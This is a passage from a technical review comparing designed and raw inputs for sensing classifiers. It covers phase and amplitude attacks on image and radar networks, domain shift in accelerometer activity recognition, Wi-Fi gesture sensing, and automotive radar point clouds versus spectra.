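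The results show that changing phase alone can defeat these networks. However, Eilers and colleagues did not train a network on magnitudes only, which is the comparison an engineer needs before dropping phase. Such a network would be immune to phase attacks, but it would rely entirely on magnitudes, so a magnitude attack might harm it more than it harmed the networks in the study. Dropping phase could also discard useful evidence, since a network given only the phase reached 97% accuracy in the test by Chakraborty and colleagues on radar images of vehicles.

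The input format also matters. Rotating the phase of a complex value with magnitude 0.004 changes the input by at most 0.008 if the network receives real and imaginary parts, but can change it by 180° if the network receives the angle itself. Magnitude and unwrapped phase together resisted random noise better than either alone in the joint radar model, but this sensitivity could make the combination especially easy to attack.

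Adversarial training is an alternative to removing phase. Eilers and colleagues trained networks only on unrestricted attacks, and this also made them more robust to attacks on phase or magnitude. Complex-valued networks mostly resisted unrestricted attacks at least as well as real-valued ones, but a real-valued ConvNeXt did better on the prostate scans until the researchers added adversarial training.

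### Phase and amplitude in photographs

Dropping the Fourier phase of a photograph would remove most of what people use to recognise an object. An outline appears where many waves change brightness together, which depends on their phases, or where each wave starts. For example, the four-sample signal (1, 0, 0, 0) is a single pulse whose four Fourier coefficients all equal 1. Shifting the third coefficient's phase by 180° gives (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5), which has the same Fourier magnitudes but is no longer a single pulse.

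Convolutional networks often respond more to magnitude, usually called amplitude in this field. In *Amplitude-Phase Recombination*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2021) combined the phase of a picture of a revolver with the amplitude of a picture of a jigsaw puzzle. People still recognise a revolver, but a network classified the image as a jigsaw puzzle. Chen and colleagues argue that relying on amplitude makes networks brittle, because noise and other common damage mainly change the amplitude of high frequencies. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Phase and Amplitude-aware Prompting* (2025) likewise associates phase with structure, and amplitude with texture that noise easily alters. But the division can't be that clean, because random noise, like the phase attack, can turn a weak coefficient to almost any angle.

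Chen and colleagues tested their idea by swapping amplitudes between training pictures while keeping each picture's phase and label, so the network had to rely more on phase. They tested four network designs on a version of CIFAR-10 with 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur and fog. Swapping amplitudes reduced the average error from 29.0% to 19.7%. Their full method had an error of 10.0%, but it also used image alterations from AugMix, an earlier method that had an error of 12.5% without any swapping.

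The method helped much less against deliberate attacks. Adding it to a simple form of adversarial training raised accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, from 43.2% to 45.7%.

Attacks on ordinary networks seem to work more through phase. Tan, Kawamoto and Kera (2022), in *Adversarial amplitude swap towards robust image classifiers*, attacked CIFAR-10 pictures with projected gradient descent (PGD), then combined the phase of each attacked picture with the amplitude of the original, and vice versa. The error rates of networks with ordinary training were:

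| Network | No attack | Full attack | Only the attacked phase | Only the attacked amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5.2% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 37.8% |
| WideResNet | 6.0% | 99.8% | 76.5% | 36.0% |
| DenseNet | 6.6% | 100.0% | 87.4% | 50.4% |

The attacked phase alone did about twice as much damage as the attacked amplitude alone. But PGD had searched for a change to the whole image, so neither half is the strongest attack possible on phase or amplitude alone. Even the amplitude half raised ResNet-18's error from 5% to 38%, and someone attacking a network that ignores phase would search for a stronger amplitude attack.

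Training can also change which part of the signal is more fragile, even when the network's design stays the same. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DAT*, repeated the swap with four attacks. An ordinary network again did worse with the attacked phase, but an adversarially trained network did worse with the attacked amplitude. Mixing amplitudes from other pictures into the adversarial training further improved accuracy with the attacked phase and hardly changed accuracy with the attacked amplitude.

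Tan and colleagues also trained networks on the recombined pictures. Training with attacked amplitudes raised ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD from 0.0% to 30.6%, and its accuracy on the most severely damaged pictures from 80.9% to 84.9%. Training with attacked phases raised these accuracies to 33.5% and 82.9%, but lowered accuracy on clean pictures more. Both kinds of training made the network more robust without removing amplitude or phase from the signal.

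These findings do not transfer directly to radar, because phase in a photograph encodes spatial shape, while the phase that a CVD drops encodes timing. In radar, the closest parallel to an object's outline is the order of movements in a fall, which also depends on phase.

### Frequency bands

Instead of separating phase from amplitude, an engineer can remove a range of frequencies. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, placed a fixed *low-pass filter* in front of a network. It kept the lowest 22% or so of the Fourier coefficients of each CIFAR-10 picture, phase included, and removed the fine detail. They compared it with adversarial training and with AutoAugment, which trains the network on a varied mixture of altered pictures. The accuracies were:

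| Pictures | Ordinary training | Low-pass filter | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 96.3% | 92.4% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Blurred as if by textured glass | 56.8% | 87.7% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 74.5% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 81.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Changed contrast | 82.3% | 69.2% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| Average over all damage | 77.3% | 83.0% | 81.0% | 86.1% |

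The filter raised accuracy on glass blur by 31 points but lowered it on fog by 8 and on changed contrast by 13. Yin and colleagues explain that blur and noise mostly affect high frequencies, which the filter removes, while fog and contrast changes mostly affect low frequencies, which are all the network has left to use. Adversarial training produced a similar trade-off without a filter, because it makes networks respond less to high frequencies. Such losses can be missed in an average, so the right filter for a camera depends on whether blur or fog is more likely.

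The CVD produced the same kind of trade-off in Zhou and colleagues' radar tests, halving the errors from added noise but doubling those from dropped frames.

AutoAugment, which varies the training examples and removes nothing from the input, had the best average. It improved accuracy over ordinary training on every kind of damage except pixelation. Yin and colleagues had excluded brightness and contrast changes from its training mixture because these also appeared in the test. The fixed filter had a lower average but was clearly better on glass blur.

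Knowing which frequencies are damaged is not always enough to choose the right training. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same strength as fog at every frequency, and accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. The structure of fog also depends on how the waves line up (their phase), which the random noise did not match.

A low-pass filter does not stop an attacker either. Attacks on ordinary networks contain more high frequencies than natural pictures do, so other researchers had proposed image compression as a defence. But Yin and colleagues found that an ordinary network was sensitive to changes at nearly every frequency, except possibly the very lowest, so an attacker who cannot use high frequencies can try low ones.

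## Whether designed inputs work better on new people, devices and places

Sensing systems in daily use are exposed to new people, devices and places more often than to attackers. Researchers have compared designed and raw inputs under such changes most directly with body-worn motion sensors. An accelerometer in a phone or on a strap measures acceleration along three axes, typically 20 to 100 times a second. A classifier uses a few seconds of these readings to detect whether the wearer is walking, sitting or climbing stairs. Its input can be the raw readings or handcrafted features, such as the average, spread and strongest frequency of the readings.

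### Random splits overstate accuracy

Many studies of motion sensors, like some radar studies, do not keep the people in the training and test data separate. They cut recordings into short windows and divide these at random, so training and test windows can even share parts of the same signal. *Investigating Domain-agnostic Performance in Activity Recognition using Accelerometer Data* (Hasthanasombat, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by testing on people or whole datasets left out of training. It used five-second windows that overlapped by half. If a random 70% of these had gone into the training data, about 91% of the test windows would have shared signal with a training window. A test window would share none only if both of its neighbours were also in the test data, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%.

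Accuracy can be much lower on new people with both kinds of input. *Comparing Handcrafted Features and Deep Neural Representations for Domain Generalization* (Bento, Rebelo and colleagues, 2022) cites a deep-learning study in which accuracy was 99.85% with a random split and 85.1% on people left out of training. In another study, which used handcrafted features, the figures were 98% and 85.4%. A comparison of inputs on randomly split data is therefore weak evidence of how either will perform for a new wearer.

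### The direct comparison

Bento and colleagues combined five public datasets with 63 participants in total, who wore phones or other motion sensors on places including the wrist, chest, ankle and waist. They converted all recordings to 50 readings a second and kept five activities: walking, running, sitting, standing and using stairs. This gave 43,511 five-second windows.

The researchers added a fourth channel to the x, y and z axes, the overall strength of the acceleration, √(x² + y² + z²), which stays the same when the device rotates. Convolutional networks received the 1,000 values in each window. A software library summarised the same four channels in 192 handcrafted features, which the researchers passed to either logistic regression, a simple classifier based on weighted sums, or a small network with one hidden layer. Both approaches used the fourth channel, so the convolutional networks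 also benefited from some design.

The researchers used four tests, each further from the training data than the one before:

1. Familiar people: a random 30% of the windows in each dataset.
2. New people: about 30% of the participants in a dataset, after training on the others.
3. A new dataset, after training on the other four.
4. A new dataset, after training on only one other.

They measured performance by the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most examples of an activity and most of its detections are correct. The table gives average F1 scores in per cent, with the standard deviation across datasets:

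| Model | Familiar people | New people | New dataset, trained on four | New dataset, trained on one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 92.1 ± 5.1 | 80.8 ± 9.7 | 66.9 ± 5.2 | 48.3 ± 5.4 |
| The same network with handcrafted features added | 93.5 ± 4.4 | 85.3 ± 6.6 | 67.7 ± 3.4 | 47.8 ± 3.2 |
| Handcrafted features, logistic regression | 90.5 ± 5.2 | 87.1 ± 5.6 | 71.9 ± 3.2 | 51.0 ± 3.3 |
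| Handcrafted features, small network | 92.9 ± 4.7 | 87.1 ± 5.4 | 70.1 ± 3.6 | 51.5 ± 5.3 |

Logistic regression on handcrafted features trailed the convolutional network by 1.6 points on people seen in training, but led by 6.3 points on new people and by 5.0 and 2.7 points on new datasets. Bento and colleagues conclude that deep learning does better when the test data are close to the training data, and that handcrafted features overtake it as the test data become less like the training data.

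The figures only partly fit that description. Handcrafted features had their largest lead on new people, the mildest of the three changes, and their smallest lead in the hardest test. With the small network as classifier, they slightly outperformed the convolutional network even on familiar people, so the ranking did not reverse.

The standard deviations mainly reflect differences in difficulty between the datasets, and both models were tested on the same datasets, so overlapping standard deviations don't mean that the differences between the models are due to chance. Comparing the models on each dataset would be more informative, but with only five datasets, one of two equally good models would still lead on all five about once in 16 times.

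In the hardest test, both approaches performed badly, scoring about 40 points lower than on familiar people and less than 3 points apart. Training on four datasets instead of one raised the convolutional network's score by 19 points and logistic regression's by 21, so varied training data mattered much more than the choice of input.

### Why the networks did worse

Missing information wasn't the main problem, because adding handcrafted features to the networks' inputs didn't consistently close the gap to logistic regression. These networks received both the samples and the 192 features, so they could have matched the small feature-only network by using the features alone. With new people, the added features closed 4.5 points of the 6.3-point gap. On a new dataset, they closed only 0.8 of 5.0 points when the networks were trained on four datasets, and didn't help when the networks were trained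 on one.

This supports the argument that a network given more information learns patterns that later fail. Bento and colleagues suspect the same but did not identify any such pattern. Hasthanasombat and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which only older people walked during data collection and only younger people ran, so a network could recognise walking by the way older people move.

Model size alone doesn't explain the results. Logistic regression on 192 features has only 965 adjustable numbers for five activities, so it has less capacity to memorise chance patterns in the training data. But the small network on the same features has about 25,000, and its average score across the three harder tests was nearly the same (69.6% against 70.0%). A simplified convolutional network also did worse than the standard one in all three tests.

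Training was also less stable for the convolutional networks, whose scores varied more when Bento and colleagues trained each model nine times with different settings. The researchers stopped training based on the error on a random tenth of the training data, which contains the same people and devices as the rest, so a low error there does not guarantee a low error on a new dataset.

With handcrafted features, engineers may have to rewrite the formulas for each phone or watch, whereas a trained network is easier to transfer. The experiment covered only common activities, none as brief or rare as a fall. Bento and colleagues suggest repeating the comparison for fall detection and heart recordings.

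### Inputs based on frequency

Hasthanasombat and colleagues tested a designed input much closer to the cadence-velocity diagram (CVD). They reasoned that higher frequencies are mostly irrelevant because people repeat a movement at most a couple of times per second. They took a Fourier transform of each window, kept the power at low frequencies and discarded the phase, so the point in a stride at which a window begins hardly matters. A small network then classified the spectrum.

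The comparison used three datasets with 26 participants, who wore a sensor on the right wrist while they walked or climbed stairs. The researchers trained the networks on each dataset and tested them on each, which gave nine combinations. In three of these, the training and test data came from the same dataset but from different people. On average, the small network was significantly more accurate than one of two established deep networks (p = 0.0006), but its difference from the other could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). The small network also trained at least ten times faster.

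This is direct evidence that discarding phase can work well for new wearers. But walking and climbing stairs both have a steady rhythm, which suits an input without phase, and the task had only two possible answers.

Napoli, Duarte and colleagues (2024), in *A benchmark for domain adaptation and generalization in smartphone-based human activity recognition*, made a broader comparison. They standardised six sets of phone recordings, called DAGHAR, and trained 15 classifiers on three-second windows, once as samples over time and once in the frequency domain. They first tested on new people from the same dataset, then on a dataset left out of training. The average accuracies of six of the classifiers, in per cent, were:

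| Classifier | Same dataset: time | Same dataset: frequency | New dataset: time | New dataset: frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 56.7 | 81.5 | 43.5 | 66.6 |
| Random forest | 78.8 | 85.5 | 54.9 | 72.2 |
| One-dimensional convolutional network | 83.1 | 84.3 | 72.2 | 73.9 |
| CNN-PFF, another convolutional network | 84.4 | 83.8 | 65.4 | 74.4 |
| ConvNet, another convolutional network | 83.3 | 87.6 | 60.3 | 77.1 |
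| ResNet-SE-5, a residual network | 80.8 | 79.9 | 59.4 | 71.0 |

On a new dataset, all 15 classifiers did better with the frequency input, by 1.7 to 23.1 points. The clearest case is CNN-PFF, which did slightly better with time samples when trained and tested on the same dataset, but 9 points worse with them on a new one. A developer who tested it only on the same dataset would have chosen the less robust input.

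The one-dimensional network gained only 1.7 points from the frequency input, which suggests that a suitable network can learn most of what that input offers. But its 72.2% with time samples, the best result for that input, was still lower than the 77.1% that the best network reached with frequency input.

Napoli and colleagues don't state whether their frequency input kept the phase, so it is unclear whether the gain came from removing information. If the input did keep the phase, the gain came from the format alone. It is also unclear whether removing information produced the gain in the radar experiment on CVDs.

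DAGHAR does not test the claim about handcrafted features either, because Napoli and colleagues left out statistical features to avoid introducing biases. The classical methods in the benchmark, random forests and nearest neighbours, received the same samples or frequencies as the deep networks.

### Better training instead of a different input

Supporters of learned features can reply that these networks had only ordinary training. Bento, Rebelo and colleagues (2023) tested six ways to improve that training in *Exploring Regularization Methods for Domain Generalization in Accelerometer-Based Human Activity Recognition*, using the same five datasets and 192 features as before.

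One of the two most successful was *Mixup*, which trains the network on blends of two windows and their labels:

x = λ·x₁ + (1 − λ)·x₂ and y = λ·y₁ + (1 − λ)·y₂

With λ = 0.9, a walking window and a running window become a blend that the network should label 90% walking and 10% running. This discourages abrupt changes in the output between training examples. The other method was *sharpness-aware minimisation*, which searches for weights whose error stays low when the weights change slightly.

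The table compares a residual network with and without these methods to logistic regression on handcrafted features. The figures are again F1 scores in per cent:

| Model | New people | New dataset, trained on four | New dataset, trained on one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | 81.2 | 67.2 | 46.6 |
| With Mixup | 81.7 | 71.2 | 46.6 |
| With both methods | 82.2 | 70.0 | 47.0 |
| Handcrafted features, logistic regression | 87.1 | 71.9 | 51.0 |

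Mixup almost closed the gap when the networks were trained on four datasets, but it made no difference when they were trained on one, and little difference for new people. Neither method helped the models with handcrafted features, which suggests that the fixed features already provided much of the same protection. Bento and colleagues chose the settings for each method on a small private dataset and tried few values, so more careful tuning might help the networks further.

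A later benchmark, *HAROOD* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2025), compared 16 training methods on six datasets, using both a convolutional network and a Transformer. It tested changes of person, body position, dataset and time, and no method was best in every case. All 16 methods train deep networks, so the benchmark cannot show whether any of them would beat handcrafted features.

Another approach trains the network in two stages. The network first learns from recordings without their labels, which is called *self-supervised pretraining*, and then uses the labels to learn the activities. Napoli and Borin, in *On the Components That Enable Robust Generalization in HAR Models*, pretrained with a method called time-frequency consistency, which uses two networks. The first processes each window as samples over time, and the second processes the window's Fourier transform. The networks learn to give similar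 outputs for the same window and different outputs for different windows. The first network then becomes the starting point for the activity classifier. This method also builds in prior knowledge, because an engineer has decided that the time and frequency versions of a window should produce similar outputs.

In tests on the DAGHAR data, with one dataset left out at a time, pretraining brought the largest and most consistent gains, which Napoli and Borin put at almost 2% on average. With ordinary training, accuracy rose by only 1.1 points, from 65.7% to 66.8%. Two versions of a method called DIFEX gained more, 2.5 and 3.0 points, but both did worse than ordinary training with and without pretraining.

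DIFEX is based on the opposite assumption to a power spectrum, which discards phase. Part of the network learns to imitate another network that receives only the Fourier phase, on the theory that phase contains what stays the same across datasets. DIFEX lowered accuracy by about 3 points on average, which does not support the idea that phase is the robust part of a motion signal. But DIFEX also changes training in other ways, so the result does not show that phase is fragile.

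However, Napoli and Borin (2026) found in a much larger study, *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, that pretraining alone brought limited gains on new datasets. They reported 410,400 training runs with four networks. The best version raised accuracy by 1.9 points when the phone was in a new position on the body. Changing the network so that it adjusts its filters to each input raised accuracy on new datasets by 1.4 points.

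The best combination of methods reached 70.5% on new datasets, compared with 67.6% for ordinary training. For new body positions, the best result was 52.5%, an improvement of 4.9 points. Most classifiers in the 2024 study gained more than this by switching to the frequency domain. However, three of the four networks scored only 56% to 65% with time samples in that study, so some of the frequency input's advantage may come from weaker training. The two studies also tested on different parts of the held-out datasets.

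The 2026 study also found that developers struggle to identify the most robust version of a network. The researchers saved many versions during training and chose the one that did best on data from the training datasets. When they combined all three kinds of improvement, this choice achieved only 53% of the available gain on new datasets and 26% for new body positions. Achieving the rest would have required choosing a version using test data from the new setting, which a developer does not have.

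Neither of the 2026 studies includes a handcrafted baseline. Only the 2023 study by Bento and colleagues compares improved training with handcrafted features, and it does not include self-supervised pretraining. We therefore still don't know whether a well-trained modern network now outperforms the 192 features. Researchers could find out with little extra work by adding logistic regression on these features to an existing benchmark.

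### Changes the formulas anticipate

A fixed formula can help only with a change that its designer anticipated. The overall strength of acceleration, for example, is designed to handle changes in orientation. When a phone lies still, gravity might give readings of (0, 0, 9.8) m/s² in one orientation and (9.8, 0, 0) m/s² in another, but the strength is 9.8 m/s² both times. If a network receives only this channel, rotating the phone doesn't change its input.

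The same formula removes evidence about posture. A phone in a trouser pocket is roughly upright when its owner stands and lies flatter when the owner sits. If the owner keeps still, only the direction of gravity distinguishes the two postures, and the strength does not include direction. Bento and colleagues avoided this loss by keeping the three axes as well as the strength.

DAGHAR suggests how much accuracy can fall when gravity is removed from the data. To make the datasets comparable, Napoli and colleagues removed gravity by filtering out frequencies below 0.3 Hz. The WISDM dataset already had the right units and sampling rate in the earlier version of the data, so the filter was probably the main change. The best accuracy on WISDM fell from 95.6% to 90.3% with time samples and from 98.6% to 91.7% with frequency input. The researchers did not test new datasets with gravity left in, so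 it is unknown whether removing it made the classifiers more robust.

Some device differences are harder to anticipate. The official sampling rate of the WISDM dataset was 20 readings a second, but Napoli and colleagues found that the actual rates clustered around 20, 25 and 50, with fewer than half of the readings matching the official rate. If somebody takes two steps a second and the phone records 25 readings a second, software that assumes 20 will calculate 1.6 steps a second. The error affects handcrafted frequency features and stretches the signal that a network receives. The researchers corrected it using the readings' timestamps, which other datasets don't always provide.

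A new position on the body is harder still, because the sensor then measures a different movement. At two steps a second, the waist rises and falls twice a second, but each wrist swings forward only once. Moving a device from waist to wrist can therefore halve the strongest frequency in its signal, even though the activity is the same, and rotating or delaying the signal cannot correct for this.

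Napoli and Borin measured how much such changes matter by training a simple classifier to tell which of two sources a window came from. They converted the result to a scale from 0, for sources the classifier cannot distinguish, to 1, for perfect separation. Recordings from different body positions in the same dataset scored 0.91 on average, while recordings from roughly the same position in different datasets scored 0.78. They used frequency features, so converting data to the frequency domain evidently does not remove the effect of body position.

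### Wi-Fi sensing in a new room

Wi-Fi signals can also reveal movement, because a moving body changes how radio waves travel from transmitter to receiver. Liu, Shi and Qiu (2025), in *DGAR*, describe the received channel as a sum over paths:

h = Σ αₚ · e^(−2πi·f·τₚ) + noise

Here αₚ is the strength of path p, τₚ is its delay and f is the radio frequency. A different room changes the fixed paths, which bounce off walls and furniture, and a different person changes the moving paths, which bounce off the person's body.

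An input that keeps only the magnitude of the sum still depends on the room. Suppose a fixed path has strength 1 and the path via the person's hand has strength 0.2. In one room, the two waves are in step when a movement begins and opposed when it ends, so the magnitude falls from 1.2 to 0.8. In another room, the fixed path is half a wavelength longer, so the same movement raises the magnitude from 0.8 to 1.2. A network that has learned to recognise the movement by the fall in the first room would receive a rise in the second.

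The Doppler shift of the moving path is a better starting point, because the fixed paths do not affect it. If v is the velocity of the hand and λ the wavelength, the shift at a receiver is

shift = v · (u_T + u_R)/λ

where u_T and u_R are arrows of length 1 that point from the person towards the transmitter and the receiver. The shift still depends on where the antennas are and which way the person faces. Widar3.0, a gesture-recognition system, uses a designed input meant to remove both the room and the person's orientation. It is a *body-centred velocity profile*, which describes movement relative to the person's own body.

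In a simplified example, a person pushes one hand straight forward at 1 m/s. The transmitter and receiver 1 are both north of the person, receiver 2 is to the east, and the wavelength is 5 cm.

| | Facing north | Facing east |
|---|---|---|
| Shift at receiver 1 | 40 Hz | 0 Hz |
| Shift at receiver 2 | 20 Hz | 20 Hz |
| Velocity in the room | 1 m/s north | 1 m/s east |
| Velocity relative to the body | 1 m/s forward | 1 m/s forward |

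The raw shifts differ although the gesture is the same. With two receivers, a computer can solve two equations for the hand's velocity north and east. If it also knows which way the person faces, it can convert these into forward and sideways velocity. The last row is then the same in both cases, so a network does not need examples of every orientation.

The calculation depends on an accurate estimate of the person's orientation. If the estimate is wrong by 30°, a forward push at 1 m/s is computed as a movement of 0.87 m/s forward and 0.5 m/s sideways. The formula also assumes that every moving path bounces only once, off the body, so an echo that travels on to a wall before it reaches the receiver can produce a false velocity. It doesn't correct for personal style either, so two people who push at different speeds or along different curves have different profiles in any room.

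A developer could instead train a network to ignore such differences. Liu and colleagues say that classifiers with handcrafted features often struggle in complex indoor environments. Their network adjusts its features to each recording, and its training encourages these features to vary together in the same way across the people or rooms in the training data. On three public datasets, they report F1 scores up to 5.81% higher than those of other methods for training networks to handle new people and places. This comparison with other learning methods does not show whether their network would outperform one that receives a body-centred velocity profile.

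## Raw and processed data in automotive radar

Cars already use radar for functions such as adaptive cruise control, so the choice of input comes closest to affecting the public here. The standard processing in a car radar removes far more than phase, reducing millions of measurements to a short list of points. Most perception software receives only that list.

### From radar cube to point cloud

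As in fall detection, one Fourier transform sorts echoes by distance and a second sorts them by velocity. A car radar also has a row of antennas, and an echo from the side reaches each of them with a slightly different phase. A third transform converts these differences into a direction. The result is a *radar cube*, which holds the reflected power for every combination of distance, velocity and direction. The cubes in *A Deep Automotive Radar Detector using the RaDelft Dataset* (Roldan, Palffy and colleagues, 2024) have 500 × 128 × 240 cells, or about 15 million.

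Most of these cells contain only noise. A *constant false alarm rate* (CFAR) detector usually finds the others. For each cell, it averages the power in the surrounding cells, multiplies the average by a fixed factor to set a threshold, and keeps the cell only if its power exceeds that threshold. The threshold therefore rises with the noise. The cells it keeps form a *point cloud*, a list of points, each with a position, velocity and strength.

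In the simplest version, with N neighbouring cells of ordinary receiver noise and a false-alarm probability P, the factor is

α = N · (P^(−1/N) − 1)

For 16 neighbours and one false alarm in 10,000 empty cells, α is about 12.5. Suppose the average noise power is 1 and a pedestrian's echo has a power of 20. A truck whose echo has a power of 1,000 then parks close enough to fill one of the 16 neighbouring cells.

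| | Pedestrian alone | Pedestrian beside a truck |
|---|---|---|
| Power in the pedestrian's cell | 20 | 20 |
| Average of the neighbours | 1 | 63.4 |
| Threshold | 12.5 | 790 |
| Point in the cloud | Yes | No |

Engineers call this *target masking*. They would have to lower the factor to about 0.3 to keep the pedestrian, but then roughly 73% of empty cells elsewhere would pass too. Another version, ordered-statistic CFAR, sorts the neighbours by power and replaces the average with, for instance, the twelfth weakest of the 16. It ignores a truck that fills one cell, but if the truck fills five, the twelfth weakest neighbour is part of the truck.

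A walking pedestrian may escape masking, because a different velocity puts the echo in a different part of the cube. Someone who stands still or walks across the radar's line of sight can still be masked. Once the threshold has removed the echo, a network that receives the point cloud gets practically the same input with or without the pedestrian. A network that receives the cube could still detect a slight distortion in the pattern around the truck.

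Thresholds also let through false detections. A strong echo produces weaker false copies in neighbouring directions, called *sidelobes*. Roldan and colleagues point out that a nearby object's sidelobes can be 20 decibels, or 100 times, stronger than the echo of a distant pedestrian. In one of their scenes, a van produced a ring of false points.

### The case for processed reflections

Ulrich, Gläser and Timm (2020), in *DEEPREFLECS*, argue for working with the points, which they call reflections. All three worked at Bosch, which makes car radars. They consider the advantage of raw data mainly theoretical, because it assumes unlimited network capacity and training data. The data processing inequality implies that processing cannot add information, but it doesn't guarantee that a network with limited capacity and training data will perform better on raw data. Spectra can also take orders of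 magnitude more memory to store and bandwidth to transmit, and a network for such large inputs has many parameters, so it easily overfits when labelled data is scarce.

Their last argument is directly about robustness. They say spectra change with the sensor and its *modulation* (the pattern of chirps it transmits), so a manufacturer would need either an extremely large dataset or a new one for every version of the radar.

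Two later datasets show how large this effect can be. Both were recorded with the same model of Texas Instruments radar board. Roldan and colleagues used chirps that cover 750 MHz, which gives distance cells of 20 cm, while Mallick, Yim and colleagues (2026), in *Rad-R*, used chirps that cover 2.49 GHz, which gives cells of 6 cm. A car 4.5 m long, seen from behind, can span about 22 cells in the first spectrum and 75 in the second. In a point cloud, its length is 4.5 m in both datasets because point positions are in metres.

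Ulrich and colleagues compared three ways to classify an object from its reflections. One computed handcrafted features and passed them to a random forest. Another placed the reflections on a grid of 11 by 11 cells for a convolutional network. Their own network, DeepReflecs, applied the same small calculation to every reflection in the list and then took the maximum of each result, so neither the order nor the number of reflections mattered. It had only 1,284 trainable numbers. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

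| Objects | Handcrafted features | Grid network | DeepReflecs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90.4 | 84.3 | 93.4 |
| Cars | 96.6 | 86.6 | 95.8 |
| Pedestrians | 78.5 | 61.9 | 83.9 |
| Cyclists | 47.0 | 54.7 | 71.4 |
| Harmless objects | 92.0 | 95.4 | 97.6 |

This is evidence for learned features late in the processing. All three methods received reflections as input, so the experiment cannot show how well spectra would have worked. The researchers recorded the data on a test track, using crash-test dummies as pedestrians and cyclists, and objects such as a drinks can as harmless obstacles. They kept all the data from each approach to an object in the same part of the dataset, but they did not test their claim that reflections generalise well to other versions of a sensor.

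### Learning to replace the standard processing

In *ADCNet*, Yang, Khatri and colleagues (2023) built a vehicle detector that starts from the radar's raw samples. Its first layers begin as slightly perturbed Fourier transforms for distance and velocity, and training can then adjust them. Before learning to detect vehicles, the network learned to reproduce the radar cubes that slower conventional software had computed from the same samples. This step needs no human labels, so the researchers could also use unannotated recordings.

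They tested the network on RADIal, a dataset of about two hours of driving, and compared its results with those published for other detectors. Recall is the share of vehicles a detector finds, averaged over several thresholds.

| Detector | Input | F1 score | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixor | Point cloud | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Pixor | Map of distance and direction | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| FFT-RadNet | Distance and velocity | 0.89 | 0.82 |
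| T-FFTRadNet | Distance and velocity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| T-FFTRadNet | Samples | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| ADCNet | Samples | 0.92 | 0.89 |

The largest gain by far comes from skipping the threshold that reduces radar maps to point clouds. Pixor found 32% of the vehicles when given point clouds and 82% when given maps of distance and direction. ADCNet, which uses the raw samples, led detectors that received processed maps by two or three points, but T-FFTRadNet did worse with samples than with maps of distance and velocity. In the difficult scenes, ADCNet and Pixor with its map both scored 0.81.

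The network needed a good deal of prior knowledge to make use of the samples. When Yang and colleagues started both transforms from random numbers, training did not produce a working detector. When only the velocity transform started from random numbers, the score was 0.82. ADCNet therefore resembles the known-operator designs from medical imaging, except that its operator can change during training. The researchers kept whole driving sessions out of training, but they report no test with a different radar, unfamiliar weather or interference.

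Roldan and colleagues replaced only the threshold, using a neural network that takes three successive radar cubes and marks the cells that contain an object. They used lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to generate the training labels, so nobody had to label the data by hand. The recordings come from seven scenes in Delft, two of which were kept for testing.

Their main measure is the *Chamfer distance*, which is the average distance from each radar point to the nearest lidar point plus the average distance from each lidar point to the nearest radar point.

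| Detector | Occupied cells found | Empty cells marked | Chamfer distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFAR | 0.41% | 0.015% | 6.73 m |
| Network | 62.13% | 2.77% | 1.54 m |
| Network, weakest 90% of cells set to zero | 57.9% | 2.85% | 1.92 m |
| Network, no velocity | 50.44% | 2.50% | 2.13 m |
| CFAR, no height | 11.56% | 3.1% | 4.11 m |
| Network, no height | 74.83% | 1.12% | 2.92 m |
| Network, no height, weakest 90% set to zero | 74.09% | 1.11% | 2.78 m |

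The first two rows make the difference look larger than it is, because the network marked nearly 200 times as many empty cells as CFAR did. Roldan and colleagues say that about 1% of cells are occupied. At these rates, the network's false detections outnumber its correct ones by more than four to one, though many lie at the edges of real objects, which appear larger in radar than in lidar. In the fairer comparison, which leaves out height, the network found far more occupied cells than CFAR and marked fewer empty ones.

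In the other rows, setting the weakest 90% of cells to zero hurt the full network moderately and made almost no difference to the version without height. Removing velocity hurt more. However, these averages cover every surface the lidar detected, including walls and parked cars, so a few missing pedestrians would hardly change them. The test scenes were new, but they came from the same city and radar as the training data.

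### Who decides what counts as noise

The strongest recent support for rawer data is *Rethinking Radar 3D Perception* (2026), by researchers at the universities of Stuttgart and Freiburg and at Bosch, which also developed DeepReflecs. The paper argues that handcrafted data reductions define what counts as noise before learning begins. If a weak echo falls below the threshold, the network cannot learn that it was useful. The paper's "raw" spectra are the power values after the Fourier transforms, so they lack phase and are still designed inputs in the strict sense.

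The researchers propose to let the data define noise. They hide 70% of the cells in a spectrum and train a network to predict them from the rest. If X_J stands for the hidden cells and X_R for the visible ones, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is

E[ X_J | X_R ]

A real echo spreads over several neighbouring cells, so the network can use the visible part to help predict the hidden part. Receiver noise in one cell is nearly independent of the noise in its neighbours, so the network can do no better than predict the average. This training therefore favours learning echoes over memorising noise. The network also learns steady reflections from walls, because they are predictable too.

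A refined version also blurs the visible cells to imitate the effect of losing some of the original samples. After this pretraining, the network learns to detect cars, larger vehicles and pedestrians from labelled examples. The table gives average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises when a detector finds more objects with fewer false detections. The official split of the dataset, K-Radar, puts parts of the same drive in both training and test data, so the researchers made a stricter split that keeps each drive entirely in one set.

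| Input and training | Official split | New drives | Pedestrians on new drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point cloud, labels only | 49.0 | 24.7 | 0.5 |
| Spectra, labels only | 48.9 | 30.6 | 18.7 |
| Point cloud, pretrained with SONATA | 50.8 | 26.8 | 1.8 |
| Spectra, pretrained | 55.9 | 36.4 | 21.9 |

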